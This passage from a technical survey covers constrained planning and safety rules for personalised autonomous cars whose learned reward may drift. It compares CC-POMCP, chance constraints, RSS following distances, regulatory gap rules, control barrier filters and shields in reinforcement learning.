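Multiplying the reward by ten leaves the solution of the constrained problem unchanged, but it can still stop the solver from finding that solution. After each update, CC-POMCP keeps λ between 0 and

(Rmax − Rmin) / (τ(1 − γ))

Rmax and Rmin are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and τ is an amount by which some policy can stay under the budget. Lee and colleagues prove that the optimal λ lies in this range. Whoever sets the cap has to know the range of the reward.

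The two-plan example involves a single choice, so the factor 1 − γ drops out. The reward range is 2 and plan A stays under budget by 1, so the cap is 2, which is above the optimal λ of 2/3. If retraining multiplies the reward by ten, the optimal λ becomes 6.7. Software that kept the old cap would give plan B a score of 20 − 2 × 3 = 14 and plan A a score of 0, so it would choose B every time, at three times the permitted cost. Recomputing the cap from the new range would fix this. With a budget of zero, no policy can cost less than the budget, so τ does not exist and the formula gives no cap.

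Even with the right cap, λ needs more updates to become large enough when the reward is larger. Each update changes λ by the step size times the excess cost, which does not grow with the reward. Suppose λ starts at 0 and the step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. *C-MCTS* uses this sequence when gathering training data, multiplied by a constant tuned for each task. While the planner prefers plan B, the excess cost is 2, so with the original reward one update is enough to make it stop preferring B. A reward ten times as large needs 16 updates, and one a hundred times as large needs more than 100 trillion.

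Designers can avoid both problems by rescaling every retrained reward to the same range before the planner uses it. This is easy, but the mathematics of the constraint does not require it, so designers have to add the step themselves.

### How closely solvers keep to the budget

Lee and colleagues tested CC-POMCP on Rocksample, in which a rover collects rocks whose quality it can check only with a noisy sensor. The limit on discounted cost was 1, and the average cost stayed below it on all four map sizes. They compared CC-POMCP with a simpler planner that rejected any action whose estimated cost exceeded the limit, and acted at random if it had rejected every action. Early estimates nearly always exceeded the limit, so this planner mostly acted at random, and its average cost was between 12.7 and 16.3.

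They also tested CC-POMCP on the video game Pong, with a cost for moving the paddle away from the centre. With limits of 100, 50 and 30, average costs were 99.88, 49.95 and 30.40. With the tightest limit, 20, the average was 25.36, about a quarter too high. Reward and safety conflicted in this game, and the planner's average cost was close to or above every limit. A drifted reward could create the same conflict for a car.

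Kurečka and colleagues argue that the budget update in step 6 is unsound. In their counterexample the budget is 0.5, and the first action leads with equal probability to a lucky state or an unlucky one. The unlucky state always costs 1, so the controller would have to incur no cost in the lucky state to keep the average at 0.5. CC-POMCP's formula depends on the action but not on its outcome, so the controller still has a budget of 0.5 in the lucky state and incurs an expected cost of 0.5 there. This brings the overall expected cost to 0.75. Lee and colleagues' text describes a sounder rule, which sets the new budget to the expected cost from the belief that the controller has actually reached, but the formula in their algorithm does not implement it.

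Kurečka and colleagues propose an alternative, Threshold UCT, which estimates the whole curve of achievable combinations of reward and cost at each node of the search tree, instead of a single weight on cost. It then divides the remaining budget among the possible outcomes of each action. They prove that, with enough simulations, its expected cost exceeds the budget by at most an arbitrarily small amount.

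The comparison of solvers used three tasks. In Avoid, a robot collects gold in a maze whose traps may destroy it. SoftAvoid replaces destruction with a fixed cost. In Manhattan, a vehicle accepts repair jobs and incurs a cost when it arrives late. Each solver ran 300 times on each of hundreds of combinations of map, budget and other settings. The table gives the share of combinations in which each solver's average cost was within budget at the longest planning time.

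| Task | CC-POMCP | Threshold UCT |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small maps | 59% | 78% |
| Avoid, large maps | 77% | 76% |
| SoftAvoid, small maps | 92% | 96% |
| SoftAvoid, large maps | 91% | 81% |
| Manhattan | 94% | 75% |

Some of the failures are sampling noise around a budget that the solver planned to use in full. A second criterion tests statistically whether the true cost is within 0.05 of the budget. Both solvers met it in at least 94% of cases on every task except Avoid with small maps, where CC-POMCP met it in 64% and Threshold UCT in 87%.

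Five times as much planning time raised Threshold UCT's share from 49% to 76% on the large Avoid maps, but raised CC-POMCP's share only from 58% to 59% on the small maps. CC-POMCP's small gain is what one would expect if the budget formula is partly at fault.

CC-POMCP did well in Manhattan because it refused almost all the jobs, and it earned up to ten times less than Threshold UCT. Kurečka and colleagues attribute its low earnings to slow convergence of λ. A λ that is too high creates a safety margin that no designer chose, and a larger retrained reward could remove that margin even if the constraint is unchanged.

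### Most runs can exceed a budget that the average meets

CC-POMCP uses one λ for the whole tree, although the best value may change from one step to the next. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) gives each point in the tree its own λ and updates it according to how far the futures branching from that point exceed the cost limit. This lets the planner explore a cautious first step followed by a bolder second one.

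In the Tiger problem, an agent has to open one of two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen before choosing. The cost budget was 0.9. With a single λ, the planner often opened a door at once. Its average cost was 0.66, but 59% of the 100 runs exceeded the budget. With separate values of λ, 27% of runs exceeded it, but the average reward fell from −4.83 to −16.17.

A planner can meet a constraint on expected cost even when most of its runs exceed the budget, because the runs under budget offset those over it. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report that a car meets an expected-cost limit even if most of its runs exceeded that limit.

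On LightDark, where an agent must locate itself before heading for a goal, separate λ values cut the share of runs over budget from 10% to 2%. On a carbon-storage problem with a budget of zero, the share was 80% with a single λ and 90% with separate ones, a difference of one run in ten, and the average cost was only 0.001 in both cases. Stocco and colleagues suggest that a single high λ is enough when no cost is acceptable. They also note that their method, like the ones it extends, doesn't guarantee safety if it has to stop early.

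### Solvers with the wrong model

All these planners calculate cost with a model of the world, and an accurate penalty on cost does not help if the model omits the danger. *C-MCTS* moves part of the calculation to a better model. Before deployment, it uses a detailed simulator to generate training data for a group of neural networks that predict future cost. During planning, it explores possible futures with a faster, cruder simulator and discards a branch if the cost so far plus the predicted cost exceeds the budget.

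One test used an 8 × 8 grid with unsafe squares and a cost budget of zero. Wind in the top row pushed the agent down with probability 0.3. The planner's model had no wind, while the simulator used to train the new method's networks had wind with probability 0.25. CC-POMCP, which relied on the planner's model alone, sometimes took the windy route and entered unsafe squares, even with about a million simulations per decision. The new method used 512 simulations, kept to the sheltered route and had no violations in 100 episodes. Its training simulator was slightly wrong too, but it included the wind that the planner's model left out.

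A larger error in the training simulator did cause violations. In Rocksample, the researchers made the simulator overstate the accuracy of the rover's sensor. The agent was less safe when the maximum error in the modelled accuracy was 32.5% than when it was 11.7%. With the larger error, the networks had learned to rely too heavily on the sensor's readings.

Two features of this design could make it sensitive to reward drift, although the tests did not change the reward after training. First, the networks predict the cost of continuing with a policy that is nearly optimal for the training reward. A new reward leads to different later actions, so the predictions may be too low. Second, the planner discards a prediction and keeps the branch when the networks' predictions differ by more than a set amount. Predictions tend to differ in situations the networks have rarely seen, which is where a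 drifted reward might take the car. In one test, a strict threshold made the planner discard most predictions, and the average cost exceeded the limit.

### Rewards that change while the constraint stays fixed

Some theorems deal directly with a changing reward. Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss*, consider a learner that faces a new loss (a negative reward) in every episode. The losses can follow any pattern. The probabilities of moving between states are unknown but fixed, and the costs vary randomly around fixed averages.

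They bound two quantities over T episodes. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single policy within the budget, chosen with hindsight. *Violation* is the amount by which total expected cost exceeds the total budget, or zero if it does not. With high probability, both are at most about

L|S|√(|A|T)

where L is the number of steps in an episode, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Since the bound grows with the square root of T, the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. Over 10,000 episodes, the bound on the average is a tenth of what it is over 100.

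The theorem does not limit the violation in any single episode or at any single step. In the sum, episodes under budget offset episodes over budget. In the two-plan example, an episode of plan B is 2 over budget and an episode of plan A is 1 under, so one episode of B and two of A count as no violation. The learner could also go over budget mainly in the weeks after the reward changes and make up for it later.

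The way the algorithm works makes this plausible. It keeps a running total of past overspending, Q, and looks for a policy that minimises V × loss + Q × cost, where V is a constant. It also adds a term that discourages sudden changes of policy. The ratio Q/V works like λ. Without the added term, plan B would stay ahead of plan A until Q exceeded a third of V times B's advantage in reward. Overspending therefore has to accumulate before the constraint affects the choice, and more must accumulate when the reward is larger. Qiu and colleagues limit this by assuming that no loss exceeds 1 in size, which again requires a reward with a known scale.

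The bound is also very loose for a system of realistic size. Qiu and colleagues count each state separately for each step of the episode. The grid of gaps and closing speeds from the discussion of shields has 28 states and two actions, so a one-minute trip with one decision per second has 28 × 60 = 1,680 states. If each step costs at most 1, the violation cannot exceed LT, and the bound falls below LT only after |S|²|A| episodes, or about 5.6 million trips. Until then the theorem guarantees nothing, though the algorithm may do far better in practice.

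Other assumptions fit a personalised car poorly. The learner must observe the true state and, after each episode, see the loss for every situation, including those it did not visit. The losses must also not depend on the random course of events, which rules out a reward that the car retrains on its own trips.

Still, the result supports keeping the safety rule fixed. Qiu and colleagues cite known counterexamples in which the losses and constraints both change arbitrarily, and no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than T. A learner can adapt to a changing reward partly because the constraint stays fixed.

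### When zero risk is impossible

The best argument for an expected-cost limit is that it remains usable when every action carries some risk, as when repeated brake failures left the shield unable to let the car coast. Such a limit can distinguish a likely failure from an unlikely one. If braking fails once in 1,000 attempts, and a failure at a short gap causes one violating step, each attempt at a short gap has an expected cost of 0.01.

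A budget of 1 would then allow 100 such attempts in a trip, with about a 1-in-10 chance of at least one violation. Few people would accept that, so the designer would need a much smaller budget. The calculation makes this choice explicit, but it depends on the failure rate. If ice raises the rate to 1 in 10, the true expected cost is a hundred times the calculated one.

An average also doesn't show how violations cluster. The expected cost is the same whether one trip in ten has a single violating step or one trip in a hundred has ten. A *chance constraint* instead limits the probability that a run contains any violation. A limit of 5% would rule out the first pattern and permit the second.

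*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to estimate this probability from the belief, and uses the network to restrict a tree search. In 100 simulated runs of each task, the failure rates were 1% for localisation (target 1%), 0% for aircraft collision avoidance (target 1%) and 5% for carbon storage (target 5%). Zero failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, so the aircraft result does not establish that the system met its target.

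Moss and colleagues' planner loosens its limit during the search when the actions it examines look too risky, so that at least one is always available. With a rigid limit, the failure rates were 66%, 3% and 69%. They explain that a rigid limit doesn't adjust to what the search has found. This resembles the failure of the simple planner that Lee and colleagues tested, which acted at random once it had rejected every action. But a planner that can loosen its own limit may at times accept more risk than its designers specified.

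Chance constraints still average over what the controller might observe. *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) gives the example of a robot that can pick up a cup with either hand. Either hand has a 10% chance of causing a collision, which is within the 20% limit, and the left hand succeeds slightly more often, so a planner with an expected-cost or chance constraint picks the left. If the robot's sensor then reports no cup, the probability that the robot has caused a collision is 28%.

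Wang and colleagues require the limit to hold after every possible observation, which only the right hand satisfies. Their rule would prevent the robot from reaching a point where the risk, calculated from its belief, exceeds the limit. It would not reduce collisions in this example, since both hands cause them equally often. For a car that must act on a doubtful sensor reading, this safeguard could be worth some loss of performance.

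## Calculating the gap a vehicle needs

Designers must specify which states are forbidden for both shields and limits on expected cost. If they choose badly, the car can obey the constraint until a collision is unavoidable. Whether Sheng and colleagues' 2 m rule protects anyone depends on how early the controller starts to brake to keep that distance.

### How much distance braking uses up

Suppose a car is closing at 5 m/s on a car ahead that holds its speed. The controller that Sheng and colleagues built can brake at 0.6 m/s² at most, so it needs 8.3 seconds to match speeds. In that time the gap shrinks by

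5² / (2 × 0.6) = 20.8 m

To keep 2 m in hand, the controller must start braking when the gap is at least 22.8 m.

If the car ahead is also slowing, at the model's limit of 0.5 m/s², the closing speed falls by only 0.1 m/s each second. At motorway speeds, a closing speed of 5 m/s then takes 50 seconds to reach zero, and the gap shrinks by 5² / (2 × 0.1) = 125 m, so braking has to start at 127 m. Sheng and colleagues treated any gap over 120 m as free driving and left it out of their data, so the controller would have to start braking before the car ahead came within the range its reward covers.

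The controller also issues only one command a second. If the gap is 6 m and the closing speed is 5 m/s, a car that holds its speed is 1 m from the car ahead when the next command arrives.

If the car ahead brakes harder, the controller has no useful command. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the leader brakes to a stop at 1.46 m/s², the mildest rate that counted as hard braking in the recorded data. The leader stops in 308 m, but the follower needs 750 m. The follower would have to start 444 m behind to keep the required 2 m gap, and the example driver preferred a gap of 24 to 48 m. A production car would presumably also have an emergency brake, but its safety would then depend on that brake rather than on the 2 m rule.

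### States from which the car can still keep its distance

A set of states is *forward invariant* under a controller if a car that starts in the set never leaves it. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls a set *controlled invariant* if some controller can make it forward invariant using only commands within the car's limits. For continuous speeds and distances, a controlled invariant set is the counterpart of a shield's winning region.

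The set of all states with a gap of at least 2 m is not controlled invariant. It includes a gap of 3 m at a closing speed of 5 m/s, from which the car cannot avoid breaking the rule. If the car ahead holds its speed, the largest controlled invariant set that respects the rule is

gap ≥ 2 + w² / (2 × 0.6)

where w is the closing speed, counted as zero if the gap is growing. The table gives the smallest gap, in metres, at which each of the controller's three commands leaves the car inside this set one second later.

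| Closing speed | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 2.5 m/s | 7.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| 5 m/s | 22.8 | 27.8 | 33.4 |
| 10 m/s | 85.3 | 95.3 | 105.9 |

A constraint that protects the minimum gap has to cover every row of the table, and a fixed 2 m rule covers little more than the first. These numbers don't depend on the learned reward, but they do depend on the car ahead and would be much larger if it might brake.

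### How far ahead a planner has to look

Sheng and colleagues' planner has no such table, but it can partly compensate by simulating the future. If the gap is 22.8 m and closing at 5 m/s, a vehicle that holds its speed reaches the 2 m limit in about four seconds. A planner that simulates that far ahead includes the penalty for reaching the limit and can choose to brake.

A planner with a short horizon can miss a violation that the car can no longer avoid. At a gap of 15 m and the same closing speed, the car is already certain to break the rule, but full braking keeps the gap above 2 m for another 3.2 seconds. A planner with a three-second horizon would therefore find a plan with no violations. A horizon of 8.3 seconds, the time needed to match speeds, would be enough in this case, but the planner needs a 50-second horizon if the car ahead is also slowing. Mo and colleagues' supervisor has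 a 1.5-second horizon.

Discounting shortens the effective horizon further. With a discount factor of 0.95 per second (an invented value), a penalty of 10 counts as 6.6 if it is eight seconds away and as 0.8 if it is 50 seconds away.

The planner's probabilities matter even more. In Sheng and colleagues' model, an aggressive driver ahead brakes with probability 0.4 in each second, regardless of the previous second. Ten seconds of continuous braking then has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and 50 seconds about 1 in 10²⁰. A planner that minimises expected cost is right to ignore such events if the model is right. But a driver who sees a queue ahead may well brake for ten seconds, so the model gives ordinary braking far too low a probability. A controlled invariant set computed for the worst case avoids this error because it doesn't use these probabilities.

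Designers can combine the two methods by requiring every plan to end in a controlled invariant set. The table uses this combined method with a one-second horizon.

### A safe distance based on both cars' brakes

The best-known formula of this kind for road traffic comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to express a driver's legal duty of care in mathematics. For a car at speed v_r behind another at speed v_f, the minimum safe distance is

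d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the rear car may accelerate before it responds. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at B at most. The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators. For illustration, take ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², with both cars at 30 m/s:

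d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 = 79 m

The limits of Sheng and colleagues' controller (one second to respond, 0.6 m/s² for both acceleration and braking) give 754 m.

Whenever the distance is unsafe, the rear car must make a "proper response", which means it starts braking at b or harder within ρ seconds and continues until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof goes from one safe moment to the next. When a safe distance first becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for a proper response, so the cars do not collide before the next safe moment or a full stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

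The proof does not depend on why the rear car was following closely, so it covers any learned reward, provided the proper response overrides the planner. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a related reason for preferring a formula to test mileage. To show that a car causes fewer than one fatality per billion hours, a manufacturer would need about 30 billion miles of driving, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They add that a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy may be inaccurate for another, because the new policy may confuse other drivers in a way nobody modelled. Retraining the reward can change the driving policy, so a simulator that was accurate before retraining may be inaccurate afterwards.

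But the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B, and the rear car cannot know the front car's true limit. Some models avoid this problem by using the same braking rate for both cars. One is the default model in the traffic simulator SUMO, whose safety condition Alms and colleagues describe. When both cars travel at the same speed, their braking distances cancel, so the required gap is the distance the rear car travels during its reaction time, which is 15 m for 0.5 seconds at 30 m/s. The gap in the RSS example is 64 m longer, mostly because the rear car has weaker brakes.

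### The rules for approved cars and industrial robots

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane and speed without the driver's input. Up to 60 km/h, the minimum following distance is

d = v × t

where v is the car's speed and t is a time gap that rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h this gives 26.7 m. A fixed 2 m does appear in the regulation, as the minimum for a car moving slower than 2 m/s, roughly walking pace. Above 60 km/h, the car must follow the rules of the country it is in.

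This formula contains no braking term. Its time gaps follow traffic rules, as a Korean expert told the responsible UN working party in February 2021, according to session records on GlobalAutoRegs. A separate paragraph of the regulation requires the car to avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it can, unless that leader has just cut in and left less than the minimum distance. The two requirements are reasonably compatible. If both cars are travelling at 60 km/h, 26.7 m apart, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², a follower that responds after 0.5 seconds can stop in time by braking at 3.9 m/s², which is moderate on a dry road.

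Factories have a comparable rule for robots that work near people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) has since moved most of that document into the standard ISO 10218-2, where a mandatory annex covers the separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out the formula from the specification:

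S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops, S_r is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and S_s is the robot's stopping distance. C is how far part of a body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d allows for error in measuring the person's position, and Z_r allows for error in measuring the robot's.

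Himmelsbach and colleagues work through an example with a robot moving at 2.5 m/s and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s. Their result is consistent with half a second to react and half a second to stop:

S = 1.6 + 1.25 + 0.07 = 2.92 m

They leave out C and both error terms. If the sensor could misplace the person by 10 cm, the distance would be 3.02 m.

The formula assumes the person won't stop or step aside. Bricher and Müller explain in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (2025) that a system that doesn't measure the person's speed assumes 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s at distances under 0.5 m. Someone hurrying at 2.5 m/s would need 3.82 m in the example. Bricher and Müller add that the reaction time must be the worst case for the whole chain of sensors and software, including hardware faults.

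Neither car formula has a term for measurement error, so designers have to add their own margin. In the RSS example, overestimating the front car's speed by 1 m/s makes the calculated distance 3.7 m too short, in addition to any error in the measured gap.

### Correcting a command as little as possible

A *control barrier function* turns a safe set into a number, h, that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. For the car-following controller behind a car that holds its speed, a suitable choice is the spare distance:

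h = gap − 2 − w² / (2 × 0.6)

Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, give the condition that each command must meet:

h(next) ≥ (1 − β) h(now)

where β is a constant above 0 and at most 1. The spare distance can shrink by at most the fraction β in each step. For h to qualify as a control barrier function, every state in the safe set must have at least one available command that meets the condition. Full braking always does so here, because it never reduces the spare distance.

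The safety filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the acceleration u that minimises (u − u_planner)², subject to the condition on h and the car's limits of ±0.6 m/s². *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates this approach on adaptive cruise control, with limits on the car's brakes and engine.

Suppose the gap is 30 m and the closing speed is 5 m/s, which leaves 7.2 m to spare, and a drifted reward leads the planner to choose an acceleration of 0.6 m/s². If the filter can issue any value within the limits, it reduces the acceleration to 0.24 m/s² when β is 1. It brakes at 0.16 m/s² when β is 0.5 and at 0.51 m/s² when β is 0.1. A smaller β makes the filter act earlier but doesn't change the safe set.

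If the set of permitted commands is never empty, any controller that chooses from it keeps the system in the safe set. The learned reward affects only u_planner, so this guarantee still holds if the reward drifts, as a shield's does. Autenrieb and colleagues prove a similar result for a filter that itself contains a learned estimate of how much correction will be needed later. The car or aircraft stays safe even if that estimate is badly wrong.

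They added the estimate because the smallest correction now can lead to larger ones later. In simulated flights of a small drone around two obstacles from 100 starting points, their filter made about 50% less total correction than a conventional one. They trained it for one fixed planner, so a retrained reward could erase this benefit but not the safety guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the filter knows the true state, though later versions allow for uncertain positions.

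Finding a valid h is the difficult part, and *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* describes it as notoriously challenging, particularly for nonlinear systems with tight limits on their commands. For a minimum gap of 2 m, the obvious choice, h = gap − 2, is not valid. If the gap is 10 m and the closing speed is 5 m/s, one second of full braking leaves a gap of 5.3 m. From there, even full braking lets the gap shrink to 1.2 m, so the filter has no acceptable command at 5.3 m, which is more than twice the minimum.

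### When no command is safe

A better h prevents that failure, but other drivers can still put a car in a position with no safe command. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, which cannot ensure that none of them will hit it. They argue that forbidding such positions would mean "staying in the parking lot". RSS therefore aims only to keep the car from *causing* a collision, not from ever being in one.

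The UN regulation sets a similar limit for cars that cut in. The system must avoid the collision if the time to impact, at the current closing speed w, exceeds

w / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

when the other car enters the lane. This is a stopping calculation with a 0.35-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², and it applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the limit is 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 m. If a car cuts in closer than that, the regulation doesn't require the system to avoid a collision, but it still has to try to reduce the risk.

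The software needs a rule for these cases. An RSS car keeps braking. Autenrieb and colleagues' filter can relax the learned condition when necessary, but never the barrier condition. If no command meets the barrier condition, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution, and the designers have to supply a fallback.

Braking for the car ahead can also endanger the car behind. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 4 m/s² while another follows 15 m behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide about four seconds after the first began braking, at a relative speed of 4 m/s. Braking more gently might avoid this collision but cause one with the car ahead.

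RSS makes each driver responsible for the distance to the car ahead. Every other vehicle then places at most an upper limit on a car's acceleration, and the car can satisfy all the limits by obeying the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at once. Making only the rear driver responsible avoids this contradiction and settles who is at fault, but people in both cars may still be hurt.

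Reward drift can make this conflict more common. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the leader brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower responds after 0.5 seconds. A follower 60 m back can stop in time by braking at 4.4 m/s², while one 30 m back needs 6.3 m/s². The harder braking leaves the driver behind the follower less room for error. A minimum gap that protects the car's own passengers can therefore still put the people behind them at risk if the learned preference changes.

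### The objection that long gaps stop traffic

Drivers object to long gaps because other cars move into them. Each cut-in makes the distance unsafe again, so the car slows, opens another gap and invites another cut-in. Long gaps also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues share the concern about traffic, warning that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks the road. They also warn that a formula that sets no limit on how hard the front car can brake treats every car ahead as stationary.

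The table applies the RSS formula at 30 m/s with the same response time and acceleration as before. The last column assumes cars 5 m long that all keep exactly the minimum distance.

| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at up to | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 135 m | 770 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m | 1,280 |
| 4 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 45 m | 2,140 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m | 2,450 |

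Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set these values, since they determine what every driver may assume about the others. They add that automated cars usually respond faster and brake better than human drivers, so a shorter distance can be safe for them. The last two rows give similar distances, the third by assuming that the front car brakes more gently and the fourth by fitting better brakes to the rear car. The choice of value matters because the guarantee in the third row does not hold if the front car brakes harder than 5 m/s². Better brakes do not depend on that assumption, but they shorten the distance safely only if they still deliver 6 m/s² on a wet road.

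When another vehicle cuts in and leaves too short a gap, the UN regulation requires the car to restore the minimum distance at the next opportunity. It must do so without harsh braking, except in an emergency, and in a way that limits *string instability*. This is when each following car amplifies the speed changes of the one in front. According to session records on GlobalAutoRegs, the group extending the regulation to higher speeds also worked on preventing it. The rule keeps traffic moving, but the gap may stay below the minimum for a while after each cut-in, and during that time the regulation no longer requires the car to be able to stop if the new leader brakes as hard as it can.

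## Experiments that change the policy or the preference under a fixed constraint

According to the proofs, a shield or safety filter with a correct model works for any learned reward. Experiments can test whether this holds in working software and whether the safety component has side effects on the policy. Most of the relevant experiments vary the policy, by training it or comparing learning algorithms, and a few vary a preference directly. Nearly all give the safety component an accurate model of its environment, so they are better evidence about failures of the learned part than about failures of the safety rule.

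### One shield, from random to trained policies

Carr and colleagues tested shields on learning agents in six small simulated worlds. In one, a robot crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is. In another, a rover with noisy position and fuel sensors has to cross a grid before its fuel runs out. Each shield was computed in advance, in less than three minutes. An untrained agent acts almost at random and a trained one pursues its reward, so a single training run tests the same shield with very different policies.

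The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, out of 5,000, for one of the five learning algorithms. The figures are averages over the six worlds. (The paper's caption calls them violations per episode, but an episode can have at most one.)

| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
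| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, learning reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 63% to 20%. With a shield, no violations occurred at any stage. Even a random policy was safe with a shield. In the maze, it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, while an unshielded one crashed after about 12.

The trained agents without a shield kept crashing partly because they weighed the crash penalty against other rewards. One agent in the maze could have been in more than one column. It valued moving south at 784 and moving west at 733, so it went south, although this was dangerous from one of its possible positions, and it soon hit a trap with a penalty of 1,000. Carr and colleagues also added the list of actions the shield would have permitted to an unshielded agent's input, but that agent still earned far less than a shielded agent that received only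 the raw observations.

In another test, the researchers changed the reward and kept the shield. The new reward gave the agent credit at each step for getting closer to its target. This test comes closest to reward drift under a fixed constraint, but the researchers wrote the new reward by hand, and they report only how much reward the agents collected, not their violations. They suspect that the new reward encouraged the unshielded agents to take more risks.

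The last two rows of the table give the results for a temporary shield. In the runs whose rewards Carr and colleagues plot, the shield was active for the first 1,000 episodes. If the table's figures come from the same schedule, sudden removal led to violations in 47% of the remaining episodes. Gradual removal worked much better. The shield acted with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agent occasionally received the penalty for a forbidden action and learned to avoid it. Both groups were safer than agents that had never had a shield, but neither was perfectly safe.

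### Shields inside a planner

Shields can also be added to controllers that choose their actions by planning, as the car-following controller does. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, added them to POMCP, the tree-search planner that CC-POMCP extends. They computed the winning region either for the whole problem at once or in pieces. For each method, they built one kind of shield that removed unsafe first actions before the search began and another that checked every action in every simulated future, giving four kinds in total.

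They ran each version ten times on each of nine grid problems. Without a shield, the average number of unsafe states per run was between 0.5 and 192.1, depending on the problem. None of the 300 runs with a shield had any unsafe states. The whole-problem calculation exceeded its one-hour limit on three problems, so those have results only for the piecewise shields.

The four shields were equally safe but led to very different performance. On the largest refuelling problem, the planner earned −199 without a shield, −248 with a shield on the first action only, and 934 with a shield on every simulated action. A planner that checks only the first action still simulates futures in which it later does something unsafe, and those futures affect how it values its options. But shielding did not always help. On the largest rock-collecting problem, the planner earned 1,008 without a shield and 540 with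 the better of the two piecewise shields.

POMCP represents its belief with a sample of possible states, called particles. Sheng, Parker and Feng warn that the sample can miss an unsafe state, in which case the shield may permit an action it should block. With 10,000 independent particles, for example, a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being missed. The sizes of the probabilities therefore matter for a planner that estimates the belief support by sampling, even though the theorems about belief supports do not depend on them.

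### Blocking, replacing and correcting actions

A safety component can block unsafe actions in advance (masking, as in a shield), correct them as little as possible (projection, as in a safety filter), or substitute another safe action (replacement). In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared the three methods in simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times from different random starting points. All three methods used the same set of safe states.

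No protected agent violated the safety rule during training. The unprotected agents kept violating it even after their performance had levelled off. The simulation's random disturbances always stayed within the range the researchers had assumed when they computed the safe set.

The number of interventions varied much more. On the pendulum, the same algorithm produced one policy that the projection filter had to correct on 28% of steps in the final tests and another that it never had to correct. The difference was that the first policy learned from the corrected actions, while the second learned from its own proposals, with a penalty for each unsafe one. Both were perfectly safe because the filter never failed. If it had a small chance of failing at each intervention, only the first policy would have exposed the pendulum to that risk.

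Krasowski and colleagues also found two problems with projection. It puts the system at the edge of the safe set, where fewer safe actions are available at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost none. A policy optimising a reward that has drifted towards shorter gaps would keep making such proposals. Small rounding errors can also make the filter's optimisation problem unsolvable. The researchers suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the safe set instead.

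### When distance is one of the preferences

Some personalised robots have no minimum gap at all. de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, trained a robot that lets its user choose how much weight to give to keeping its distance, saving time and imitating a demonstrated path. The user can change the weights at any time without retraining. Within 2 m of a person, the distance term at each step is

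−10 × (2 − d)² / 1.7²

where d is the distance in metres. At 1 m this is −3.5. If the user sets the weight on distance to zero, the robot loses nothing by passing close to a person, provided it doesn't touch them. The penalty for a collision is always 1,000.

The researchers ran 100 simulated trips with each of 33 combinations of weights. With all the weight on distance, the robot's closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 m, and it came closer as that weight fell. A robot trained without any of the three preferences came within 0.64 m and treated the person much like any other obstacle. The designers intended the distance to change with the preference, and no rule set a lower limit.

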